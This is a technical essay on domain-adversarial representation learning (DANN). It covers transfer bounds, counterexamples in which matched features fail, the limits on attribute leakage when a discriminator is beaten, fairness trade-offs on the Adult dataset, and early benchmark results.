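The random projection hid the domain and much of the grammar with it. Structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs with features common to both domains, hid the domain about as well but kept the grammar. It had the lowest target error, though the gain over the original features was modest. Half of the 1.796 divergence would by itself allow a target error of 90%, but the tagger's actual error was 25.3%, so a large divergence does not mean that transfer will fail.

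### Why a modest discriminator is enough

Ben-David and colleagues first considered a stricter distance, which takes the maximum over all measurable sets of inputs, not only those H can pick out. Finite samples cannot give a reliable estimate of that distance for arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences that cannot cause errors. Suppose the task classifiers are linear, and one camera leaves a faint pattern in its images that only a deep network could detect. If the pattern does not change how often any two linear classifiers disagree, it adds nothing to the bound.

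The same two domains can therefore be close or far apart depending on the choice of H. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the two extremes. The divergence between any two domains is zero if H contains only the two constant classifiers, but if H contains every possible classifier, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

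This is why DANN requires the discriminator to be able to represent whatever the task classifier can. Ganin and colleagues write this condition as H_y ⊆ H_d, where H_y and H_d are the classes of functions that the task classifier and the discriminator can compute. They took it from the 2006 version of the bound, which uses the divergence for H itself. That version is not quite sound, because its proof compares the domains on regions where two classifiers in H disagree, and H often does not contain those regions.

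Ganin and Lempitsky had set a stricter condition, that the discriminator's class contain H_yΔH_y. They suggest that one way to meet it is to place two copies of the task classifier side by side and add a small network that learns to output 1 when their outputs differ. The logistic regressor in the two-moons experiment meets the looser condition but not the stricter one, because two linear boundaries disagree on a pair of wedges that no single linear boundary can separate from the rest of the space.

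Even the stricter condition requires a discriminator only a little more than twice the size of the task classifier, which is a very small network when the classifier is a single linear layer. A developer who only wants transfer has no theoretical reason to build a larger one, but the bound does not cover what a stronger attacker could recover from the features.

### Features that match perfectly and fail

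Ben-David and colleagues assumed that β is small for any reasonable features. Adversarial training changes the features, however, and β can change with them.

An encoder that output the same vector for every input would match the domains perfectly, but the task classifier could not learn the source labels from that vector, so a high source error would reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which the domains match and the source error is zero, but the target error is as high as possible.

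The inputs are single numbers, uniform between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. Source inputs have label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs have label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain, so β is 0 if H is the class of such interval classifiers.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can beat chance. But label 1 belongs to the features above 1/2 in the source and to those below 1/2 in the target. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, but their labels are 1 and 0. Any output a classifier gives at 0.8 is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every point between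 0 and 1, so err_S + err_T = 1 for every classifier, and β rises from 0 to 1. The bound still holds, but it now allows a target error of 100%, which a task classifier with no source error will reach.

An encoder that still adds 1 to source inputs but maps each target input x to 2 − x avoids the problem. Both domains are again uniform between 0 and 1, and label 1 now lies above 1/2 in both.

| Features | ½ d_HΔH | β | Target error of an interval classifier with no source error |
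|---|---|---|---|
| The raw inputs | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 50% |
| x + 1 for the source, x − 1 for the target | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| x + 1 for the source, 2 − x for the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DANN's objective uses only source labels and the domain of each input, so it has the same value for both encoders, and the training data give no basis for choosing the one that works.

Zhao and colleagues then prove a bound that replaces β with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. If f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities of label 1 at x in the source and target, the distance is the average of |f_S − f_T| over the source or over the target, whichever is smaller. For the bad encoder's features it equals 1. This distance measures the cause of the failure, which is that the same feature value means different things in the two domains, but the failure is no easier to detect because f_T is unknown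 without target labels.

### Unequal label proportions

In that example, half of each domain has label 1, so a better encoder could succeed. If the label proportions differ, no encoder can match the domains perfectly and also be accurate on both. Zhao and colleagues prove that, whenever the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do,

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

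Here d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distribution of predictions computed from the features cannot differ between domains more than the distribution of the features does. In each domain, the distance between the distributions of predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the error. The result follows from these two bounds and the triangle inequality.

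Suppose half the source examples and 90% of the target examples have label 1, and the features match perfectly across domains. The midpoint of the two label distributions is 70/30, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The distributions themselves have entropies of 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.735. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the difference, about 0.147 bits. The source and target errors must sum to at least half of that, or 0.073.

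The smallest possible sum of the two errors is much higher, as simple counting shows. If the features match perfectly, the task classifier outputs 1 equally often in both domains. If it does so for 50% of inputs, it can be perfect on the source but misclassifies at least 40% of the target. If it does so for 90%, it can be perfect on the target but misclassifies at least 40% of the source. At rates in between, the errors are split between the domains, and their sum is never below 0.4. With imperfect matching, the two rates of predicting 1 can differ by at most half the H-divergence, so the sum is at least 0.4 minus that amount. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. For their example of the two uniform domains, it gives 0, but the true sum is 1.

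Using separate encoders for the two domains, as in ADDA, does not lower the minimum error, because the argument depends only on the features the encoders produce. The argument applies to any pair of domains. If they are men and women, and the two groups have different rates of the outcome, then a classifier using features that hide gender perfectly has the same minimum error. Longer training can make transfer worse, as Zhao and colleagues saw on digits with unequal label proportions.

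### Overlap and lost information

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) presents a related critique. It shows that matching the domains can fail even when the link between inputs and labels is the same in both, a condition that favours transfer.

In their example, each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The label is 1 when x₂ is positive. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. The encoder may keep only one coordinate. Whichever it keeps, the features are uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, and a single threshold classifies the source perfectly. If the encoder keeps x₂, the classifier also makes no errors on the target, but if it keeps x₁, the classifier learns to predict 1 for negative values, which is right for every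 source point and wrong for every target point.

Matching the domains can fail because the encoder gives different inputs the same features. Suppose inputs of type A always have label 1, inputs of type B always have label 0, and the encoder maps both to the same vector. If type A makes up 90% of these inputs in the source domain but only 10% in the target, the vector predicts label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, even though the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in both. An invertible encoder avoids this problem by giving every input its own features, but it cannot make domains overlap if their inputs don't. An encoder that brings such domains together must therefore merge some inputs.

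Johansson and colleagues also prove that fixing an encoder never increases the divergence and never decreases β. A fixed encoder leaves the task classifier fewer functions to choose from, so there are fewer ways to tell the domains apart and fewer ways to predict correctly in both. Training lowers the terms of the bound that developers can measure, while β, which they cannot measure, may rise.

Their other objection is that matching distributions is stricter than necessary. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 1, the target is uniform between 0 and 1/2, and the labelling rule is the same. The source covers every target input, so with enough data a classifier trained on the source alone would work. Yet half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5 for threshold classifiers, and DANN would change the features to remove a harmless difference. The same problem arises when the target contains only some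 of the source's digits.

Their replacement bound depends on the *support* of each distribution, the region where it has any examples. It has three parts:

- The source error, with each example weighted by the ratio of target density to source density. Where the source density is below a chosen minimum, the weight is 1.
- A penalty for target inputs that fall where the source has too few examples.
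- The extra target error that arises when the encoder merges inputs.

In the example with uniform domains, source inputs below 1/2 get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. The weighted source error then equals the target error exactly, and the other two parts of the bound are zero. If source and target are exchanged, half of the target has no source examples near it, and the penalty is 0.5. If the supports have no overlap, the bound gives no information. The part that depends on merged inputs also cannot be observed, so Johansson and colleagues recommend reducing it indirectly, by training the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the input from the features.

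### Encoders with too much freedom

The condition H_y ⊆ H_d concerns the discriminator. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) found in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that matching the domains is a weak constraint when the encoder has large capacity.

Matching the feature distributions does not guarantee low target error if the encoder can compute any function and the supports of the two domains do not overlap. In the simplest case, half of each domain has label 1. The encoder maps the source inputs with label 1 to a vector of ones and the others to a vector of zeros. On the target, it can map any half of the inputs to ones and the rest to zeros. Whichever half it chooses, the features match perfectly and the source error is zero. If it chooses exactly the wrong half, every target prediction is wrong.

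Shu and colleagues show that the HΔH-divergence stays at its maximum of 2 even when adversarial training rules out encoders whose features do not match. This contradicts a common defence of the method, that the smaller class of networks should have a smaller divergence. The class still contains pairs of networks whose encoders match the domains but treat the source identically and the target in opposite ways. Such a pair agrees on every source input and disagrees on every target input, which makes the divergence 2.

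This complements the result of Zhao and colleagues. The bound equals 1 under two different choices of H. If H contains only the classifiers on one fixed set of features, the bad encoder gives a divergence of 0 and a β of 1. If H contains whole networks, with every encoder that matches the domains, half the divergence is 1 and β is 0 because H includes the good encoder.

Real encoders are finite, and gradient descent does not search every possible function. Shu and colleagues think these limits explain why adversarial training works as often as it does, and they left a theory of finite networks as an open problem. Their experiment with matching at different layers suggested that a deep encoder's flexibility matters in practice too.

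Their remedy adds the assumption that inputs form clusters, each with one label. Training then penalizes uncertain predictions on the target and predictions that change when the input changes slightly. Both penalties push the task classifier's boundaries out of dense regions. If the assumption is true, this excludes some of the networks that match the domains but get the target wrong. It is false in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the target is one dense stretch with the true boundary in its middle.

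### Theory since 2025

The Ben-David bound remains the usual starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents the bound and then adds the impossibility result that making the inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) keeps the bound's joint error and half the HΔH-divergence. For networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then predict the label from them, it adds a term that grows with the error in the predicted concepts.

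Other recent bounds account for labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) bounds the target error using a divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This divergence would capture a mismatch like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example. Since the target has no labels, the method has to use the network's predictions instead and update them during training, and wrong predictions could hide the mismatch again. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends earlier bounds for unequal label proportions to the case where one domain has classes that the other lacks.

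*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) identifies a flaw in the bound in which Zhao and colleagues replaced β. The last term of that bound compares f_S and f_T at the same input, but f_S is undefined at inputs that never occur in the source. In the example with the uniform domains, the term is 1/2 for the raw inputs if the source rule "1 above −1/2" and the target rule "1 below 3/2" extend along the whole line. It is 0 if both domains use the rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2", even though every example and label stays the same.

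Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, with a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique. They then compare the labels within each pair, which is possible even when the supports do not overlap. The resulting bound also covers regression and noisy labels, and it can be estimated from data that include target labels. It can therefore help to diagnose a shift after the fact, but a developer without target labels cannot use it to check whether adaptation has worked.

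The same concern arises in simulation-based inference, where a network learns from simulated data to estimate physical quantities, such as an infection rate, from real measurements. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, argue that matching simulated and real data does not preserve the information needed for the estimate. Their method translates a simulated observation into the style of real data and back, then requires the network to recover the original quantity, which is known because the observation came from a simulator. On their four benchmarks, a version of DANN did better than no adaptation only in some settings.

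Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that the classical bounds are too pessimistic because they describe the worst classifier in a class. They start from a probability distribution over possible problems, each consisting of a source, a target and a labelling rule that both domains share. After the learner has seen the source labels and the unlabelled target, each labelling rule that remains possible has a probability. The average uncertainty about the target labels under those probabilities sets a minimum error for any learner.

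Suppose two rules remain possible in the example of Zhao and colleagues, and they give opposite labels to every target input. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit per input and no method can average less than 50% error. If one rule has a 90% probability, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and predicting with the more likely rule gives an average error of 10%. The 90% comes from the distribution over problems, which someone has to choose before seeing any target labels.

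## Theory of leakage: what a beaten discriminator proves

The bounds on transfer limit how much a difference between domains can harm a task classifier, but not what someone else can learn from the features. Concealment depends on how much information about the attribute the features contain, and a discriminator stuck at chance puts no upper limit on that.

### The loss as a lower bound

Suppose half the inputs come from the source and half from the target. Before seeing any features, an attacker has one bit of uncertainty about the domain of an input. The *conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees the features, and the information in the features is one bit minus that remainder. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove that the best possible classifier,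 which outputs the true probability of each class given the features, has an average log loss equal to the conditional entropy. Every other classifier has a loss at least as high. With everything in bits, it follows that

information about the domain in the features ≥ 1 − loss of any discriminator

If a discriminator has a loss of 0.2 bits, the features contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the label it predicts. A discriminator that always outputs a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so the inequality gives only a lower bound of zero, which holds for any features.

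The bound can be loose even in the one-number example, with a source feature at 1 and a target feature at −1. The feature determines the domain, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. With weight w = 1, the discriminator's loss is 0.313 nats, or 0.452 bits, so the bound is only 0.548 bits. If w grows to 10, the loss falls almost to zero and the bound rises almost to 1 bit, although the features are the same.

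Adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the information that features carry about the domain. The encoder can reduce this bound by removing domain information or by encoding it in a form the current discriminator cannot use, and both changes look the same in the training log.

The method is commonly described as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target features, which equals the information the features carry about the domain when both domains are equally common. The claim goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the adversarial game for generating images. Applied to features, its result is that the best discriminator outputs p_S/(p_S + p_T), where p_S and p_T are the densities of source and target features at a given point. Where source features are three times as dense as target features,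 it outputs 0.75. With that discriminator, the average log probabilities of the correct answer on source and target features add up to −log 4 plus twice the divergence.

The equation requires that the discriminator can be any function and has reached its optimum. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) takes the maximum over all discriminators. Shu and colleagues also write their domain loss this way, but the discriminator they train has one hidden layer of 100 units.

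Removing the restriction on the discriminator would not give a usable test. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that an unrestricted discriminator optimized on a finite sample inevitably reaches perfect separation. Two finite lists of feature vectors will almost never have a vector in common, so some function outputs 1 on every vector in one list and 0 on every vector in the other, even when both lists come from the same distribution. A test on a finite sample has to restrict the discriminator or score it on examples it did not train on.

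### Every classifier has to fail

Features are independent of an attribute when every region of the feature space contains the same fraction of each group. A classifier tests this for one region, where it outputs 1. Zhao, Tian and colleagues define the *inference advantage* of a class of attackers as the largest difference any attacker in the class achieves between how often it outputs 1 for people with the attribute and for people without it. This is half the H-divergence, with the two groups as the domains. If the features contain no information about the attribute, the advantage is zero for every class. Zero advantage proves that the features contain no such information only when the class includes all classifiers.

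When both groups are equally common, an attacker with advantage 0.12 can be right 56% of the time. When one group is rare, accuracy can fail to reveal a leak. Suppose 10% of patients have a chest tube, and one feature is switched on for 80% of them and for 20% of the other patients. The advantage is 0.6, and patients with the feature switched on are about three times as likely to have a tube as patients overall (31% versus 10%). But since 31% is still less than half, the most accurate attacker always answers "no tube" and is right 90% of the time, the same as a blind guess.

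### An attribute stored as a product

An attacker may succeed because it can compute functions that the discriminator could not. Let the features be two independent signs, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attribute is their product ab, so it is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ.

A logistic discriminator outputs σ(w₁a + w₂b + c). Knowing only a does not help predict ab, because b is equally likely to be either sign, and the same is true of knowing only b. The gradient of the average loss is therefore zero when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero. The loss is strictly convex, so these weights are its only minimum. With them, the discriminator outputs one half for every input, its loss is 1 bit, and its guesses are right half the time.

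The gradient that reaches the encoder is the discriminator's error multiplied by its weights, which are zero. Reversing the gradient or raising λ therefore leaves it at zero. Flipped labels and the confusion loss fail for the same reason. Longer training doesn't help either, because this discriminator has already reached its optimum.

An attacker network with one hidden layer recovers the attribute perfectly. One hidden unit computes max(0, a + b), another computes max(0, −a − b), and the output is their sum minus 1. When the signs agree, the sum is 2 and the output is +1. When they differ, the sum is 0 and the output is −1. The attacker has nine parameters, compared with three for the discriminator. The features contain the full bit of information about the attribute, but the discriminator's loss did not reveal it.

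Whether a linear classifier can find the attribute also depends on how we measure success. A flat boundary that cuts off the corner where both signs are +1 classifies three of the four combinations correctly, so a linear attacker can reach 75% accuracy. The log loss never favours that boundary, because the penalty for confident mistakes on the fourth combination outweighs the gain on the other three.

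Longer products are harder to detect. If the attribute is the product of ten signs, any nine of them together contain no information about it.

### A discriminator that lags behind

An attacker the same size as the discriminator can also succeed if the discriminator was not optimal for the final encoder. In the one-number example, this happens just after the features pass each other, when the source feature is at −0.05, the target feature is at 0.05, and w is still 1.8. The discriminator gets both wrong, and its loss is about 1.07 bits, higher than the 1 bit from guessing 50/50. If training stops there, an attacker that also has a single weight can train on the fixed features until its weight is −100. It then gives each example a probability of 0.993 for the correct domain. The large weight makes up for the small distance between the features.

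If training continues, the features keep swinging back and forth. The discriminator is right for about half of each cycle and wrong for the other half, so its average accuracy is near 50%, even though the domains can be separated at almost every moment.

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the game converges assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. They thought this would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would also cause overfitting. Instead, they took one discriminator step at a time and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum. DANN also takes single steps, and updates its encoder at the same time. When Elazar and Goldberg used an attacker with the same design as their discriminator, it predicted the attribute better than chance from features that had reduced the discriminator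 to chance.

Freezing the encoder and training two new attackers on its features helps show why a beaten discriminator missed a leak. If an attacker with the discriminator's architecture succeeds, the discriminator had fallen behind the encoder, and more discriminator steps per encoder step may help. If that attacker fails but a larger or different network succeeds, the discriminator's function class was too narrow, and extra steps would not have helped. A discriminator can have both problems, and the first attacker may also fail because it trained badly.

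### Perfect transfer with the domain in plain view

None of this has to be a problem for someone who only wants transfer. Suppose the features are two numbers, u and v. The task label determines whether u is +1 or −1, and each label is equally common in both domains. The value of v is +1 for every source input and −1 for every target input. A task classifier that predicts the label from the sign of u makes no mistakes in either domain, while an attacker who looks at v identifies the domain every time. If the class of task classifiers includes only those that ignore v, every term of the Ben-David bound is zero. If it includes all linear classifiers, the divergence is at its maximum and the bound is useless, even though the features are the same.

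Source data alone cannot show that the task classifier should ignore v, because v is always 1 on the source. Suppose the classifier outputs σ(4u + w_v·v + c). With w_v = c = 0, it is right everywhere. With w_v = 5 and c = −5, it gives identical outputs on the source, but on the target it computes 4u − 10, which is always negative, so it gets half the inputs wrong. A discriminator helps to prevent this failure.

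Ordinary training would probably avoid the harm here. Because v is 1 for every source input, the loss always has the same gradient with respect to w_v and c. Their difference therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually small, while the weight on u keeps growing. Once that weight exceeds the difference, every target prediction is correct.

The two examples can be combined by replacing v with two random signs whose product is +1 in the source and −1 in the target. A logistic discriminator then does no better than chance, and a task classifier that gives both signs a weight of zero makes no mistakes in either domain. Weights of k and −k would do equally well on the source, where the two signs are always equal, but could cause errors on the target. Ordinary training would probably avoid such weights, because the two weights have equal gradients on the source, so their difference stays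 at its small starting value. A network with two hidden units still identifies the domain of every input. Training has succeeded if the domains are scans and photographs, but if they are men and women and the goal was to hide gender, the features still reveal every person's gender.

### The cost of hiding an attribute related to the task

Hiding an attribute that is correlated with the task label forces a classifier to make errors, however good the discriminator is. If the features are independent of group membership, any classifier that uses only them outputs 1 equally often in both groups (*demographic parity*). Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their true rates of the outcome. The counting argument for domains with unequal label proportions gives the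 same result. The bound is tight because, if the outcome coincides with group membership, the true rates differ by 1, and a classifier that always outputs 1 has an error of 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. The error rates for men and women under a classifier with demographic parity must therefore add up to at least 19.7%. Women are about a third of the dataset, so if all the errors fell on them, the overall error rate could be as low as 6.4% while 19.7% of women got a wrong prediction.

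Exact parity is rare, and a classifier can make fewer errors by predicting high income more often for one group. The bound then becomes 0.197 minus the gap between the two groups' prediction rates. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income, with a discriminator that had 50 hidden units and tried to predict gender. The table's last column applies their bound to the gaps they measured.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in prediction rates | Lowest possible sum |
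|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by five sixths, and the overall error rose by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error but barely reduced the gap further. The theorem does not require that extra error, since the lowest possible sum of the two groups' errors hardly changed. The stronger adversary probably removed information about income that had little to do with gender. Zhao and Gordon measured only the predictions, so a gap of 0.028 does not show that gender was missing from the features.

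Hiding the attribute can also make error rates more equal across groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference in error rates is small if the features match, the groups' best decision rules are similar, and the labels contain little noise. On Adult, the difference stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 at every weight, which they attribute to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of an attacker, in a setting where people release processed data for an agreed purpose and want to keep another attribute private. Their lower bound has the same form as the Jensen–Shannon bound for unequal label proportions, but with the best possible attacker's advantage in place of the distance between the features. It is similarly loose. For Adult's income rates, hiding gender perfectly would force the two groups' errors to add up to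 at least only about 0.022. Zhao and Gordon's bound is much stronger here. It uses the largest difference between the groups' features over all regions, which equals the attacker's advantage, so the errors must add up to at least 0.197 minus that advantage. To reach a sum of 0.10 on Adult, a developer has to leave an attacker an advantage of at least 0.097, enough to guess gender correctly 55% of the time in a balanced group.

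A weaker guarantee avoids the conflict by counting only information beyond the task label as leakage, as He and colleagues do for chest X-rays. Under this definition, features that contain only a person's true income class leak nothing and allow perfect predictions, although they give an attacker an advantage of 0.197 on gender. The definition suits a hospital that is willing to disclose the diagnosis, but not someone who has promised to hide gender altogether.

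These theorems set limits that no method can beat, but a real method may be far from them. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) derives the exact trade-off for encoders restricted to certain kernel spaces. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) criticizes earlier evaluations for mostly comparing models with one another, which cannot show how far any of them is from the best achievable result.

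The adversarial weight is also an awkward control because it sets a penalty for leakage without limiting how much can occur. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) shows that many earlier methods optimize approximations of a problem with explicit limits on unfairness. Its method lets the user set those limits and adjusts the weights during training.

### Information relative to a class of attackers

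The total information in the features measures what an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn, which is often the wrong attacker to consider. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They contain almost complete information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader with limited computing power and no key learns nothing.

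They therefore define information relative to a class V of predictors. A predictor in V may see the features z or see nothing, and either way it outputs probabilities for the attribute A. The *usable information* is

I_V(z → A) = (lowest average log loss in V without z) − (lowest average log loss in V with z)

Usable information is never negative, because V must allow its predictors to ignore z. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary Shannon information. For a yes/no attribute and classifiers that can output any constant probability, enlarging V never reduces usable information. In the product-of-signs example, usable information is 0 bits for logistic classifiers and 1 bit for networks with one hidden layer. More generally, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains, an attribute stored in a highly nonlinear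 form can have high total information but low linearly usable information.

Under this definition, a beaten discriminator proves that the usable information for its class of models is zero, provided it has reached the lowest loss possible for that class on the final features and that loss is no better than a constant guess. The proof does not extend to other model classes.

Xu and colleagues tested whether features trained to resist one class of attackers also resist others. They used three datasets (Adult, German credit records and a set of health records) and three classes of attackers. One class predicted the attribute by a weighted vote of nearby training examples, and the other two were small neural networks of different depths. Features usually resisted the class they had trained against better than they resisted the others. In one case, features trained against the voting method looked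 evenly mixed, yet a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857. The AUC is the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5. An attacker can therefore succeed by using a different method, as well as by being larger.

Processing can add usable information, just as decryption makes a message readable, but it never adds Shannon information. Features computed from a tweet therefore contain no more Shannon information about race than the tweet does. An encoder trained to predict mood could still make race easier for a simple classifier to predict than it was from the raw text.

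### From a finite test to a guarantee

Xu and colleagues also show when an estimate from a sample can be trusted. Their theorem applies to N independent examples and to predictors whose log probabilities lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimated usable information differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

Here R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. It typically shrinks like 1/√N and is larger for more flexible classes.

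The guarantee is weak unless the test set is large. Suppose the attackers' probabilities must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a test on 10,000 people estimates the usable information at zero. Even if R is ignored, the true value could be as high as 0.18 bits at 95% confidence. For a balanced yes/no attribute, that is compatible with an attacker who is right 74% of the time. Testing a million people would lower the limit to 0.018 bits, or about 58% accuracy.

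Testing one trained attacker on 10,000 new people measures its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, but the result applies only to that attacker.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst has found the best predictor in the class for the sample. This is realistic for a logistic classifier, because its loss has no misleading local minima, but not for a neural network, where failing to find a good predictor looks the same as the features containing no information. The test data must come from the same distribution as the records under attack, and the attacker must have no other information. The guarantee can fail, even if every calculation was right, when the attacker has several records about one person or outside knowledge correlated with the attribute.

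Zhao, Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of any attacker without outside information. If H is the conditional entropy of a yes/no attribute given the features, the attacker errs at least H/(2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. For perfectly hidden features and a balanced attribute, H is 1 and the formula gives 19%, although the true minimum is 50%, so the bound is loose. The greater problem is that nobody can compute H for real features. In their experiments they used the loss of the best adversary they had found, which is never lower than H. In the example of the product of signs, a logistic adversary has a loss of 1 bit, which would put the error rate at 19% or more, but the network with two hidden units makes no errors.

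A test can cover all attackers if the features have only a few possible values. The two signs have four combinations, and an analyst can count how often the attribute occurs with each. No attacker, whatever the size of its network, can do better than guessing the more common answer for each combination. This works only for very small representations, since even 256 yes/no features have 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

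The other way to protect against every attacker is to limit by design how much each record reveals. *Local differential privacy* adds random noise to each record so that changing the input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The developer chooses ε. The same factor limits how much any output can favour one group over another. With ε = 1, no attacker can guess a balanced yes/no attribute from one record with more than 73% accuracy. The limit loosens as records accumulate, and five separately protected tweets by one author raise it to 99%. When Zhao, Tian and colleagues compared this kind of noise with adversarial methods, the noise hid attributes effectively but significantly reduced accuracy on the task. The gradient reversal layer hid attributes about as well as the best of the other methods and reduced accuracy less, but it provides no limit that holds for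 every attacker.

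## Experiments on transfer accuracy

The theory shows that matching the domains can fail, but not how often it fails with real networks and data. Researchers measure this by adapting a network and testing it on target examples whose labels were not used in training. They usually compare its accuracy with that of a network of the same design trained only on the source, and with that of a network trained on target labels, which shows roughly how much adaptation could improve accuracy.

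### The original results

The best early evidence for the method is the image results that Ganin and colleagues published in final form in 2016. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
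| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |

(For MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits into patches of colour photographs, the paper prints 52.9%, but its own accuracies give 56%.)

The first row is the case developers care about most, because a computer can draw and label as many images as they want. Ganin and colleagues made about 500,000 pictures of numbers from Windows fonts, varying the position, rotation, colours and blur, and adapted from these to photographed house numbers. DANN closed 80% of the gap, but this was a gain of only 4.4 points out of a possible 5.5, because the synthetic images were already a good substitute for the photographs. On MNIST-M it gained 24 points, which was little more than half the gap.

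They also tested the Office photographs, starting from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures rose from 64.2% to 73.0%, which was a record. The other two transfers were between webcam pictures and pictures from a better camera, and the unadapted network was already at least 96% accurate on both.

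DANN's one clear failure was adapting from MNIST to SVHN, where it did no better than the unadapted network, which was right about 25% of the time. Ganin and colleagues link this to the features before adaptation. A network trained on SVHN's house numbers already mixed the two domains to a large extent, while one trained on MNIST kept them well apart. If that is the reason, adversarial training worked best where the domains already overlapped.

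DANN's gains were much smaller on product reviews. The reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which makes twelve pairs of source and target, and the task is to predict whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. Each network was trained on 2,000 labelled source reviews, and DANN also used 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat an ordinary network on nine pairs, lost on two and tied on one, but its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. The probability that DANN was the better method was 0.87, according to a statistical test. Ganin and colleagues call the improvement significant, which seems too strong for a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

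### Better transfer from domains that are easier to tell apart

The review experiments also produced a result that does not fit the usual explanation of why DANN works. Ganin and colleagues repeated the experiment on features from a stack of *denoising autoencoders*, networks that learn without labels to reconstruct an input from a corrupted copy. They trained the autoencoders on both domains, with a corruption probability of 50% and no discriminator.

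An ordinary network trained on the autoencoder features averaged 80.3% on the target, 4.2 points more than one trained on the original features. Yet a linear classifier could separate the domains more easily with the autoencoder features. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory of Ben-David and colleagues.

The increase in domain separability does not strictly contradict the bound, which only limits the target error from above. Part of the increase may also come from longer vectors. The autoencoder features had 30,000 numbers per review, compared with 5,000 for the original features, and Ganin and colleagues note that domains tend to become easier to separate as the representation gets longer. Still, the result counts against the idea that features transfer because they hide the domain.

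The autoencoder features raised average accuracy by about four points and made the domains easier to tell apart. Running DANN on top of these features added one more point, bringing the average to 81.3%, and made the domains much harder to tell apart.

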